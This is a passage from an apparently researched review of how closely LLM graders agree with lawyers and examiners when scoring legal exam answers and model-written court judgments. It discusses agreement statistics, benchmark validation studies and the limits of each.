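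Even so, the eight markers differed by as much as 6 points on one answer. Strecker and colleagues point out that markers also disagree about which mistakes should fail an answer on their own. For example, some consider an imprecise statute citation unforgivable, while others are more lenient.

These figures don't transfer directly to civil judgments. Lawyers probably agree more often on whether two judgments order the same person to pay the same sum than on what mark an essay deserves, because the question is much narrower. Assessing the reasoning as well is closer to marking an exam.

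### Why a majority vote flatters the grader

Many studies compare the grader with the average or majority verdict of several lawyers, but compare the lawyers with each other. This favours the grader, because an average contains less noise than one lawyer's grades. Klein and Hart's professors, for example, correlate at 0.58 with each other, but the expected correlation between one professor and the average of the other 15 is about 0.74 (the square root of 0.58 × 0.95). A grader that correlated at 0.70 with the professors' average would therefore be slightly worse than a typical professor, even though 0.70 is higher than 0.58.

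A majority vote has the same effect. Nagl's example is Legal Research Bench, a 2026 test in which models answer US law questions and a grader checks the answers against yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys. On 341 of these checks, graders from three providers agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64.

A simple calculation shows how much of that difference could come from the majority vote. Suppose each attorney is right on 90% of the checks, their errors are independent, and half of the checks deserve a "yes". Two attorneys then agree 82% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.64, the same as the real figure. The majority of three attorneys is right 97.2% of the time. A grader that is also right on 90% of the checks, with independent errors, would agree with the majority 87.8% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76.

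On these assumptions, the real graders were a little less accurate than a single attorney, although their kappas were higher. But the assumptions overstate the majority's accuracy, because attorneys probably find the same questions hard and make some of the same errors. The published figures therefore don't establish whether the graders were better or worse than a single attorney.

Comparing each attorney with the same majority would give the attorney the unfair advantage instead, because the attorney's own vote is part of that majority. A fair comparison has to leave that vote out.

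### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a test in 2025 that does this. The alternative annotator test asks whether a grader could take the place of one of the human assessors. For candidate judgments, it works as follows:

1. At least three lawyers and the grader score the same judgments independently.
2. The researcher sets one lawyer aside and uses the others as the yardstick. For each judgment, the researcher measures how closely the grader matches the remaining lawyers, and how closely the excluded lawyer matches them. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the measure is the share of the remaining lawyers who gave the same verdict. With numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores (the root mean square).
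3. Whichever of the two is closer wins that judgment. If they are equally close, both win. The share of judgments that each one wins is its winning rate.
4. The researcher compares the two rates but allows the grader a margin, ε, because it is cheaper than a lawyer. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the human assessors are experts. A significance test then checks whether the grader's rate is above the lawyer's rate minus ε by more than chance would explain.
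5. The researcher repeats this for every lawyer, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three lawyers and a grader mark 100 candidate judgments as pass or fail, and we compare the grader and the first lawyer with the other two lawyers. The grader is closer to those two on 8 judgments, the first lawyer is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count as wins for both, so the grader's winning rate is 0.88 and the lawyer's is 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the grader's rate has to exceed 0.72, which it does comfortably. With a margin of 0.1, it has to exceed 0.82, and the difference is too small to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

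The choice of margin can therefore decide whether a grader passes, and a grader can pass while doing somewhat worse than the lawyers. Passing is also easier when the lawyers disagree a lot, because the grader is then compared with lawyers who match each other poorly. Nagl reports that the grader for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed against three experts whose agreement with each other was only 0.49 on quadratic weighted kappa. Passing shows that the grader agrees with those experts about as well as they agree with each other, but it doesn't show that the grader or the experts mark accurately.

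With three lawyers and pass-or-fail verdicts, the test also favours the majority. Suppose two lawyers pass a judgment and one fails it. If the researcher sets aside a lawyer who passed it, the remaining two disagree, so the grader and the excluded lawyer tie whatever the grader decides. If the researcher sets aside the dissenter, the remaining two agree, so the grader wins if it passed the judgment and ties if it failed it. The grader therefore does better by siding with the majority, even if the dissenter has the better legal argument.

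### When the court's decision is one of several defensible ones

Adding assessors can reduce the noise in human scores discussed so far, but it does not remove the disagreement that sometimes arises between lawyers because the law supports more than one answer.

According to Nagl, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that exam candidates have an *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. An examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. The rule rests on the freedom to choose an occupation, because these exams control entry to a profession. If a candidate sues, the courts check in full whether the examiner rejected a defensible answer, but they give examiners more freedom in judging how persuasive or well structured the answer is.

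The latitude means that an examiner may not mark a defensible result as wrong, but a weakly argued solution can still earn fewer points than a strong one. Under a related rule on follow-on errors, an examiner must not penalise a mistake again in later steps if the candidate reasons correctly from it.

Universities follow the same idea. In its marking guide, Goethe University Frankfurt tells markers that a model solution often contains only one possible route, and that any well-reasoned solution can earn a good grade. If the model solution does not cover an alternative, markers should ask the exam's author how to treat it. US professors also seem to reward argument. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that essays that covered the major issues and argued both sides of them tended to get high grades.

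How far this applies to court outcomes depends on what the score is for. If researchers want to know whether a model can predict what a particular court will order, the court's decision is the right answer by definition, even if another court would have decided differently. A candidate judgment that argues well for another result is still a failed prediction. If they want to know whether a model can write a legally acceptable judgment, the court's decision is only one example of such a judgment, and answer latitude matters.

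In the invented loan case, the court treated a payment of 12,000 as repayment of principal and ordered the borrower to pay 108,000. Candidate A treated it as interest and ordered 120,000. If the contract is unclear on this point, both readings may be defensible. A grader that compares A with the reference would still mark the reason and the sum as wrong, and perhaps also the outcome, because A allows the claim in full. An examiner following the German rules would accept the result if A argued it properly. Even if A's reading were indefensible, the examiner would not mark A down a second time for the sum that follows from it.

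Other parts of the judgment leave little or no room for disagreement. If the contract plainly says how to apply the payment, or if A contains a subtraction error, 120,000 is wrong however well it is argued. Someone with legal training has to decide which points are open, preferably before seeing the candidate judgments, because it is easy to find a defence for almost any result afterwards.

An exam candidate can also acknowledge that two solutions are defensible, but a court has to make one order, which binds the parties. The losing side may be able to appeal, and a successful appeal can make the reference answer wrong. Suppose an appeal court in the loan case holds that the lender sued the guarantor in time and makes both defendants liable for 108,000. Candidate B, which was wrong according to the first judgment, now matches the final result, but a test set that still uses the first judgment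 would count it as a failure.

Researchers can check whether a higher court changed a judgment before they use it as a reference, but a judgment that nobody appealed may still be wrong, because parties often accept a doubtful judgment when an appeal costs too much. A reversal may also rest on evidence that the first court never had, so the first judgment might have been right on the facts before that court, which are also the facts that the candidate received.

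A more thorough remedy is to accept several answers. Nagl recommends validating graders against a set of acceptable grades wherever more than one is defensible, and cites Guerdan and colleagues (2025), who found that graders performed up to 31% worse when they were chosen using labels from assessors forced to pick a single answer. For civil judgments, lawyers could list the acceptable outcomes for each disputed point and the orders that follow from each. This would take far more work than copying the court's decision from a database.

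There is little evidence on how current graders handle defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. Nagl searched up to October 2026 and found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on either. However, the BenGER grader disagreed with human reviewers particularly often about results reached by another route.

### Three examiners and 26 graders in the Thai bar exam

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examined what graders do when the marking rules leave a question open. It again used exam essays, not judgments. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three questions on partnership and company law, with reference answers. Forty-two law students and practitioners, along with eight language models, answered the questions. The examiners did not know that any of the answers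 came from language models.

The main comparison used five participants' answers to three questions, 15 answers in all. All three examiners and 26 graders scored each answer from 0 to 10, using the same question, model answer and official marking regulation. Nobody had trained the examiners to mark alike, and none of them saw the others' scores.

The regulation combines two judgments: whether the final answer matches the model answer, and how good the reasoning is. For a matching final answer, the reasoning determines the score:

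| Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

The regulation does not define these categories further, and it has no rule for an answer that reaches the correct result but leaves out the decisive section of the statute.

That gap mattered for the second question. An electrical goods company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the model answer, the seller could demand the price from the company, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code prevents a company from relying on its directors' lack of authority against someone who dealt with them in good faith. The second part of the question concerned a contract made by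 the new directors, which also bound the company.

One participant answered both parts correctly and argued that, without publication, outsiders could not be taken to know about the change, but did not name Section 1023/1. Examiner A gave the answer 1 point, B gave it 7 and C gave it 8. The three graders that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

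Examiners A and B and all three graders noted the absence of Section 1023/1, but they weighed it differently. A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable. B thought the rule was implicit in the argument and, like C, considered the reasoning good. The graders called it acceptable, a category no examiner had chosen. All three graders, like A, also credited the answer with citing Section 1023, but the only section named in the published translation is Section 66, on the company's purpose.

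Two other answers to this question divided the examiners in the same way: A gave them 1 and 2 points, while B and C gave 6 to 7. These three answers account for nearly all of the difference in consistency between the examiners and the models. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three model graders. Without the three contested answers, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79. The graders' much higher alpha across all 15 answers therefore mainly reflects one legal disagreement that divided the examiners but not the graders, rather than much greater reliability overall.

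The graders also agreed with each other partly because they had a model answer. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld it, alpha among the three graders fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then compared the average scores of all 26 graders on the three contested answers. They counted a grader as agreeing with B and C if its average was at least 5, and 22 of the 26 did. Three more averaged between 4.5 and 4.83, which is closer to B and C than to A. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.33. But it gave the three answers 1, 0.5 and 5.5 points, so no grader consistently matched A's reading.

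"Siding with the majority" describes these graders only loosely. Of the 22, 16 had an average within the range of 6 to 8 that B and C used, four were below it and two were above. Not all of those 16 reached that range by interpreting the law as B and C did. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the contested answers 7.5 to 8 points for their correct conclusion, even though it repeatedly described their reasoning as wrong or incomplete.

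Stronger models were no closer to the minority view. Eight of the graders had also taken the exam, with totals from 8 to 20 out of 30. Seven of them, including the highest and lowest scorers, agreed with B and C, and the eighth was in the middle group.

The finding rests on only three answers to one question and on one dissenting examiner, A, so it is hard to tell a legitimate minority reading from one person's habits. A's general strictness explains little of the disagreement, though. On the other 12 answers, A averaged 5.50 points, compared with 6.25 for B and 6.08 for C. On the three contested answers, A averaged 1.33, compared with 6.67 for B and 7.17 for C. Nagl adds that the examiners disagreed about how to value the same answer, so the study does not test whether graders accept a different legal solution.

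Lawyers could easily disagree in a similar way about a civil judgment that orders the right payment without citing the decisive article. A researcher who chooses the grader that agrees best with the lawyers' average score will favor a grader that scores like the majority over one that scores like the minority. Akarajaradwong and colleagues therefore recommend comparing graders with each legitimate reading separately.

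Scores can also match when the assessors disagree about whether the final answer is right. Examiner B, Claude and Gemini each gave 4 points to one answer to the partnership question. B thought the reasoning was good but the final answer was wrong, whereas the two models thought the final answer was right but the reasoning was only somewhat acceptable. These scores would count as perfect agreement in a correlation or an average difference.

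The alternative annotator test can reward a compromise in much the same way. On the answer that examiners A, B and C scored 1, 7 and 8, a grader that gave 5.5 would beat all three, although none of them would have given that score. The test sets aside each examiner in turn and compares that examiner's typical distance from the other two with the grader's. The grader's distance is 2.1 points against A's 6.5, 3.6 against B's 4.3, and 3.4 against C's 5.0.

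## How often do graders match human assessors on the outcome of a case?

Agreement between graders and lawyers ranges from almost perfect to poor, depending mainly on how much the grader has to infer. Graders are very good at identifying a result that a text states outright and at copying a sum from it. They agree less with lawyers about whether two courts gave the same reason, and even less about whether an appeal succeeded. Researchers have hardly tested how well graders identify partial wins, although these are the most common result in some collections of civil cases.

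### Recognising a result that the text states

The highest agreement on outcomes comes from *LexPilot*, where the grader labels the result that a piece of legal advice predicts for each claim. To test it, the researchers sampled 100 predictions, ten from each of the ten models they were comparing, and two experts with master's degrees in law assessed them independently. The experts settled their few disagreements by discussion, and the researchers compared the grader with the final labels. They repeated this for the benchmark's two other tasks, with another 100 outputs each:

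| What the assessors had to decide | Experts with each other | Grader with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which result the answer predicts | 98% (kappa 0.96) | 96% (0.92) |
| Whether the model treated the client's account as complete | 96% (0.92) | 93% (0.86) |
| Whether a follow-up question targets the missing fact | 92% (0.84) | 89% (0.78) |

The grader and the experts did worse on the same tasks, but the grader made more mistakes. The experts disagreed on 14 of the 300 outputs. If one of them was right each time, each expert departed from the final labels about seven times on average, compared with 22 times for the grader. Part of this gap exists because the experts' own labels became the standard.

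All six kappas equal twice the raw agreement minus one, as they would if chance alone produced agreement on exactly half of the items. That is plausible for the two yes-or-no questions. But a claim has three possible results, and the courts in this dataset reached each of them in about a third of claims. If the predictions were spread as evenly, chance agreement would be about a third, and 96% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.94. Either the predictions were less evenly spread, or the experts assessed something simpler than the three labels, such as whether each prediction was right. The difference is small, but the raw agreement is the safer figure.

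A grader would probably do worse on full judgments than on advice. As the researchers point out, advice from models usually includes explicit predictions. When grading advice, the grader also has the plaintiff's claims listed next to the answer and no counterclaims to assess.

### Copying a sum and working out a total

Hu and colleagues ran a much larger test with material from court cases. From 1,000 randomly chosen cases in ChJGBench, they made 5,000 tasks, each with a passage, an instruction to extract one item, and a manually checked answer. Their grader, Qwen3-Plus, had to copy the item from the passage without rewording it. For amounts, prison terms and statutes, the researchers converted the grader's answer and the checked answer to a common format before comparing them.

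In three runs on the same 5,000 items, the grader got 4,978, 4,961 and 4,972 right, an average of 99.41%. This is strong evidence that it can find a stated item when told what to look for. The number of errors ranged from 22 to 39 per run, a difference of about a third of a percentage point.

The payment score for civil cases, however, requires more than copying figures from the judgment. Suppose a court orders a borrower to pay 80,000 in principal, 4,500 in interest up to the date of judgment, and 1,500 for the cost of recovering the debt. The grader must add up the three sums, leave out any court fees, and enter 86,000 under the borrower's name. If 86,000 does not appear in the judgment, a test of copying cannot include it.

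The 99.41% is therefore evidence that the grader can read individual sums, but not that it can calculate totals or assign them to the right people. Hu and colleagues give no breakdown by type of item or case, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 tasks concerned money, or how many came from civil cases, which make up just under half of the benchmark.

### Labelling the outcome of a whole judgment

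The copying test does not cover the outcome label either. A judgment might not contain the words "partially upheld", so the grader has to infer the label by comparing what the court ordered with what the plaintiff asked for.

In ChJGBench, Hu and colleagues give the grader only the reasoning and the operative part, so it has to do this without the background section, which sets out the claims. This often won't matter, because the reasoning may repeat the claims or the operative part may dismiss whatever the court did not award. In the invented loan case, an order to pay 108,000 followed by "the lender's other claims are dismissed" clearly describes a partial win.

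But suppose a candidate judgment orders the borrower to pay 108,000 and mentions neither the 120,000 that the lender claimed nor the guarantor. A grader that sees only this text could reasonably label the outcome "upheld", because the lender seems to have won everything. A lawyer with the full case file would choose "partially upheld" or consider the judgment incomplete. The instructions to the models under test should make such omissions less common by requiring a separate and unambiguous result for each claim and party. But weak models are the most likely to ignore this requirement, and their judgments are where a grader most needs to notice an omission.

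The high agreement in *LexPilot* is therefore weak evidence that the outcome labels in ChJGBench would match human assessors' labels. The two graders use almost the same three categories, but the *LexPilot* grader is given the claims, while the ChJGBench grader may have to infer them.

### Matching orders, issues and reasons

For items that courts can word in many ways, Hu and colleagues tested the grader's semantic matching. They sampled 50 pairs each of disputed issues, reasons and administrative orders. One item in each pair came from a candidate judgment and the other from the court's. Three legal professionals and the grader independently gave each pair one of the three equivalence labels, with the source text as context. The researchers then compared the grader's labels with the professionals' majority:

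| Item | Pairs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative orders | 50 | 0.89 |
| Disputed issues | 50 | 0.82 |
| Reasons | 50 | 0.70 |

The grader and the majority differed on 17 of the 150 pairs, so raw agreement was 89%. Hu and colleagues examined all 17. In some of the pairs of reasons, the two texts took different but legally plausible routes to similar conclusions, and it was debatable how close they were. Under the grading instructions, a different rationale does not count as equivalent merely because it is plausible or leads to the same result, but the grader must still choose between "partially equivalent" and "not equivalent".

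The disagreements about administrative orders were over details. For example, two judgments might annul the same official decision, with only one adding a condition or a further order. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether such orders are fully or partly equivalent.

Administrative orders are the closest match in this test to non-monetary civil orders, such as an order to vacate a flat or remove a wall. The kappa of 0.89 may overstate agreement on these civil orders, because administrative courts mostly choose from a short list: uphold a decision, annul it, declare it unlawful, or tell the authority to act or decide again. Civil orders are more varied, and their most important part can be a condition, such as a limit on what a guarantor owes.

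Scoring a judgment is also harder than this test. The grader assessed one pair at a time in the test, but to score a judgment it has to label every possible pair, so two lists of six reasons require 36 labels. The grader had also extracted the test items itself, so if it had overlooked one of the court's reasons, that reason would not have appeared in any pair for the professionals to check.

Hu and colleagues do not report how often the three professionals agreed with each other, so it is hard to judge how good the kappa of 0.70 on reasons is. The grader may be worse than a typical lawyer, or lawyers may find these pairs just as difficult. With only 50 pairs, each of the three kappas could easily be off by more than 0.1.

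### Deciding whether an appeal succeeded

Reported agreement is low on whether an appeal court leaves the first judgment in place, even though there are only two possible answers. In *AppellateGen*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write Chinese appeal judgments from the first judgment and any new facts. Chinese appeal courts can re-examine the facts and admit new evidence. The benchmark labels each appeal "affirm" or "reverse", and "reverse" includes changing the first judgment or sending the case back for a new trial. The dataset appears to include both criminal and civil appeals.

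The grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, uses whole-judgment scoring and gives each candidate 0 to 5 points on four dimensions. Four legal experts independently reviewed a random sample of 50 cases:

| Item | Measure | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or reversed | Cohen's kappa | 0.452 |
| Consistency of the verdict | Spearman's correlation | 0.770 |
| Consistency of the facts | Spearman's correlation | 0.453 |
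| Application of the law | Spearman's correlation | 0.630 |
| Logical reasoning | Spearman's correlation | 0.710 |

The grader and the experts had a kappa of 0.452 on reversals, which is "moderate" agreement by the usual convention (0.41 to 0.60). Yang and colleagues describe the alignment as "robust" and the agreement on reversals as "substantial", but the second label is too generous because it applies only to kappas above that range. If half of the 50 cases were reversals, as in the full test set, this kappa would mean that the grader and the experts agreed on about 73% of the cases and disagreed on about 14, even though the question had only two possible answers.

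The correlations only partly support the description "robust". All four are statistically significant at the 0.1% level, but with 50 cases, any correlation above about 0.45 would be, and the correlation for facts is only just above that. Significance at this level makes it very unlikely that the two sets of scores are unrelated, which is a low standard for a grader.

The correlation of 0.770 for the verdict looks better, and it concerns the orders themselves. A candidate judgment gets 5 points if its operative part has the same legal effect as the court's, and 3 or 4 if it rightly affirms or reverses but gets details such as the amounts wrong. The grader must give it 0 if it affirms when the court reversed, or reverses when the court affirmed. Because the scores are so far apart, a grader can achieve a fairly high correlation just by recognising whether the candidate was right to affirm or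 reverse. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well the grader judges amounts.

The two figures for the outcome are also hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, roughly two in five candidates had the wrong direction. If the experts used the same scoring rule as the grader and disagreed with it about direction as often as a kappa of 0.452 implies, one would often have given 0 where the other gave at least 3, and the correlation for the verdict could hardly exceed 0.5. Yang and colleagues do not explain exactly what the experts labelled for the reversal figure, so it may measure something other than agreement about the candidate's direction. They also do not report how well the four experts agreed with each other on the 50 cases.

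*JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. It tests models on successive stages of Chinese civil cases, including 1,000 disputes about liability for traffic accidents. It scores the written results with a language model and a measure of embedding similarity, and reports that these scores correlate highly with professional judges' ratings. This is closer to grading civil judgments than either legal advice or mixed appeals. But it covers one type of dispute in depth, and a grader that is consistently too generous could still correlate highly with the judges.

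For sums of money, *JurisBench* uses a fixed rule instead. An item of compensation counts as correct if it is within 10% of the court's figure. The margin is there because judges have some discretion over items such as mental distress. If the same rule applied to the loan case, Candidate A's 120,000 would fall just outside the range around 108,000, which ends at 118,800.

### Reading the court's own judgment

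Most of these checks concern how the grader reads the candidate. But the score also depends on how accurately a person or model read the court's judgment to produce the reference label, because a correct candidate fails if that label is wrong.

The experts who worked on *LexPilot* reviewed the data for all 432 cases. According to the researchers, the experts checked whether the extracted facts were relevant to the dispute, whether the consultations included or omitted the right details, and whether any personal information remained. The researchers do not list the labels for the courts' decisions among the things checked, although a language model did the main work of extracting information from the judgments. They also report no error rate for these labels.

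Yang and colleagues also used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label the real appeal judgments as affirmed or reversed. The same model later served as the grader. It also stated its confidence for each case, and legal experts reviewed the cases with a confidence below 0.8, about 5% of the dataset. They report a kappa of 0.827 for this subset, but they describe it first as agreement between annotators and then as agreement between the experts and the labelling process, so it is unclear which it measures.

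If it is the latter, the result is good, because these were cases where the model had low confidence. But they make up only one case in twenty, and the experts would not have seen cases where the model was confident but wrong. When the same model labels the reference and grades the candidate, it may misread a certain kind of order in both texts. The candidate can then appear to match the court because the model made the same mistake twice.

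Pairing first and second judgments adds another possible source of error. Experts reviewed 5% of the pairs and found about 96% consistent. If the other 4% combine judgments that don't belong together, and the rate holds for the whole dataset, almost 300 of the 7,351 pairs would be wrong.

In the 2024 study of UK employment tribunals, GPT-4 had trouble with successful counterclaims and labelled withdrawn claims inconsistently. Newer models probably read such judgments better, but some of these errors came from forcing a result into a label that did not fit, and a better model would face the same problem.

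### When graders agree with each other but not with lawyers

A study of mediation shows why checking one grader against another can mislead, even though it costs less than paying lawyers to check the grades. In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties reach a settlement, so there is no court decision to use as a reference. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated the mediation of 330 real civil disputes and had a language model rate the outcomes on five-point scales.

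The scales measured how satisfied the parties were, how far they had reached a consensus on the key issues, and how likely the dispute was to end up in court anyway. Nine legal experts who had passed China's national legal qualification exam took part in the validation. Three were assigned to each scale, and each of them rated 50 mediations. The researchers compared three models with the experts' majority, and also with each other. The figures are kappas:

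| Scale | Experts with each other | DeepSeek-V3 with experts | GPT-4o with experts | GLM-4-Plus with experts | Models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.302 | 0.229 | 0.409–0.557 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.820–0.905 |
| Litigation risk | 0.613 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.679–0.765 |

The models agreed with each other more than with the experts on satisfaction and consensus, and the difference was largest for consensus. On that scale, every pair of models had a kappa of at least 0.82, but no model exceeded 0.541 with the experts. The models therefore seem to share an understanding of "consensus" that differs from the experts'. Agreement with the experts was highest for litigation risk, but a researcher who looked only at agreement between models would conclude that consensus was the most reliably graded of the three scales.

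The same problem could arise with civil judgments. If three graders all label a judgment "upheld" because its text never mentions the guarantor, their agreement is no reason to trust the label.

As in *LexPilot*, the models agreed with the experts least on the items that divided the experts. For litigation risk, all three models had higher kappas than the experts' 0.613, but this doesn't show that they were better than an individual expert, because comparing them with a majority gave them an advantage. For satisfaction, the models' best kappa was only 0.358, and the experts' own figure was no better. It is doubtful whether an outside reader can assess satisfaction at all from a record of the mediation.

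The choice of statistic also affects which grader looks best. On satisfaction, GPT-4o had a higher Pearson correlation with the experts than DeepSeek-V3 (0.481 vs. 0.376) but a lower kappa (0.302 vs. 0.358). A researcher ranking mediations might therefore prefer GPT-4o, while one counting how many had a "high" satisfaction rating might prefer DeepSeek-V3.

### Stated results and inferred results

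The evidence is strongest for what a judgment states explicitly. A grader can be trusted to find "the borrower shall pay 108,000" and copy the sum. It can probably also tell that a court dismissed a particular claim, if it has the list of claims. The evidence for this second ability comes mainly from legal advice, so a researcher should still check a sample of judgments.

Graders are less reliable when they assess reasons, at least for the finer distinctions. Agreement was far above chance, with a kappa of 0.70, but the disagreements included cases in which a candidate argued differently from the court without being clearly wrong. Grades in those cases matter most for finding out whether a model reasons well.

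Partial wins are also difficult because the grader has to combine the claims, the orders, and whatever the court refused, and it may get the combination wrong even if it reads each part correctly. Neither Hu and colleagues nor *LexPilot* reports agreement on partial wins separately, and a high overall figure can hide many errors on them.

Suppose a lawyer labels 100 civil judgments and finds 60 partially upheld, 25 upheld and 15 rejected, which is close to the mix that Liu and colleagues found in their 657 cases. A grader gives the same labels, except that it labels ten of the partially upheld judgments "upheld". Raw agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.83, which most papers would present as a success. But the grader has mislabeled one in six of the partially upheld judgments, and 10 of the 35 judgments it labels "upheld" are only partially upheld.

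Researchers could avoid some of these errors by having the grader list only the sum claimed and the sum awarded for each claim and each defendant. Code could then work out whether the plaintiff won in full, in part or not at all. For the loan case, the list would show 120,000 claimed and 108,000 awarded against the borrower, and 120,000 claimed and nothing awarded against the guarantor. The grader would still have to read all four figures correctly. This method would not work for non-monetary orders, such as an order to remove a wall, where someone still has to judge whether the plaintiff got everything they asked for.

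## Does the match hold when the grader must assess legal reasoning?

Agreement on legal reasoning varies even more than agreement on outcomes. In one test, a grader gave high marks to three judgments that the official examiners failed. In another, a newer grader agreed with an examiner about as closely as trained markers did. The tests differed in grading model, criteria and kind of text. Most of the evidence comes from exams, contract questions and legal memos, so it applies only indirectly to civil judgments.

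### Three judgments that the examiners failed

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, such as a company's complaint that a public body wrongly rejected its bid. Its entrance exam gives candidates two hours to write a judgment from a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the 2025 exam, and the official committee marked the results by its usual standards. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same judgments to grade, along with the marking criteria and the correct analysis of the case.

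Each cell shows the committee's mark, followed by the grader's:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
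| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and no "cardinal" errors. All three judgments failed on both grounds, but the grader's marks would have passed them comfortably. The grader's totals were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's spanned 29, and the grader ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's.

The grader and the human assessors nearly agreed on language and differed most on the law and the facts. Their scores in the logic row may not be comparable. Karp and colleagues call this criterion "logic flow" in their results, but they prompted the grader to assess whether the orders were precise and enforceable.

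The committee's cardinal errors included naming the wrong number of adjudicators, leaving out signatures, and citing provisions that did not exist or did not apply. (The paper contradicts itself about the adjudicators. Its answer key accepts a single member, but one passage criticises Claude's judgment for naming one instead of three.)

A list of points handles errors like these badly, because each error can lower the score only for its own criterion. If a judgment relies on an invented article but is otherwise perfect, it loses at most the 30 points for legal provisions and still passes with at least 70. The committee could fail such a judgment outright, but the grader's prompt did not include that rule.

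Adding the rule would probably not have been enough, because the grader deducted only two of those 30 points each time. Its remarks on Bielik's judgment help to explain why. The appeal depended on Article 107 of the procurement law. The company had submitted an incomplete document, and according to the answer key, paragraph 2 required the buyer to ask for the missing material. Bielik's judgment relied on paragraph 3, which contains a ban on supplementing documents. The committee concluded that the judgment had misidentified the core legal issue. The grader identified the same mismatch but labelled it "a minor discrepancy". The committee also found that Claude's judgment cited articles that do not exist, while the grader described the provisions as "correctly referenced".

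So the grader had the right answer and, in Bielik's case, detected that the judgment departed from it, but gave the departure too little weight. The prompt may have contributed, because it lists twelve points that a correct answer should cover, from the filing deadline to the division of costs, without marking any as decisive.

This is a tiny sample, with one case, three judgments and one grader. Procurement appeals also have strict formal rules of their own, so an error that is fatal there might be minor in a loan dispute. The committee knew that language models had written the texts, which could have lowered the marks it gave, although its members denied this.

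The study also provides little evidence on whether the grader would misread an outcome. The committee considered the result of Claude's judgment largely correct but gave the judgment 30 points, because applying the law counts for more on this exam than the decision itself. A grader that checked only the outcome might have been right to accept it.

### What a rubric and a sample solution change

GPT-4o was already an old model when Karp and colleagues used it, and it is also a weak grader of ordinary law exams. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 26 other models on two sets of German exam answers. One set is the 16 mock-exam answers in public law that Strecker and colleagues used to compare human markers with and without a rubric. The other is 71 take-home papers in criminal law.

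Each model graded every answer three times under each of four conditions. It received either a minimal prompt, detailed instructions with a rubric, the instructions with a sample solution, or the instructions with both. The researchers then calculated quadratic weighted kappa between the model's grades and the expert's. These are the results for three of the models:

| Grader | Subject | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
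|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Public law | 0.576 | 0.846 | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | Criminal law | 0.309 | 0.557 | 0.392 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4o | Public law | 0.283 | 0.279 | 0.409 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4o | Criminal law | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.168 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.1 | Public law | 0.596 | 0.399 | 0.470 | 0.361 |
| GPT-5.1 | Criminal law | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.086 |

With only a minimal prompt, even GPT-5 agreed poorly with the expert in criminal law. A sample solution and a rubric each helped most models, and the rubric usually helped more, even though the solution was more detailed. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that a rubric shows how many points each step is worth, while a grader with only a solution has to work out how far an answer falls short and then convert that into a grade.

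However, giving a grader more material does not always help. GPT-5.1 did best with the minimal prompt and worst with both the rubric and the solution. GPT-4o also did poorly when given both, which makes the marks it gave in Poland less surprising. A newer grader might have detected more of the errors there, but Karp and colleagues did not test one.

In public law, GPT-5 agreed with the instructor as closely (0.911) as human markers using the same rubric did on average. This comparison is fairer than most because both the model and the markers are measured against the instructor's grades, so neither benefits from being compared with a majority. But it covers just 16 answers to one exam question, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call the figure preliminary.

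Kappa can also be this high despite many small errors. GPT-5 gave exactly the instructor's grade 29% of the time and came within one point 67% of the time. The remaining third of its grades were off by at least two points on the 18-point scale. It graded higher than the instructor 60% of the time and lower only 10% of the time. Because the instructor's grades ranged from 1 to 15, errors this small lower a quadratically weighted kappa only slightly. Two extra points can still determine whether an answer near the pass mark of 4 passes.

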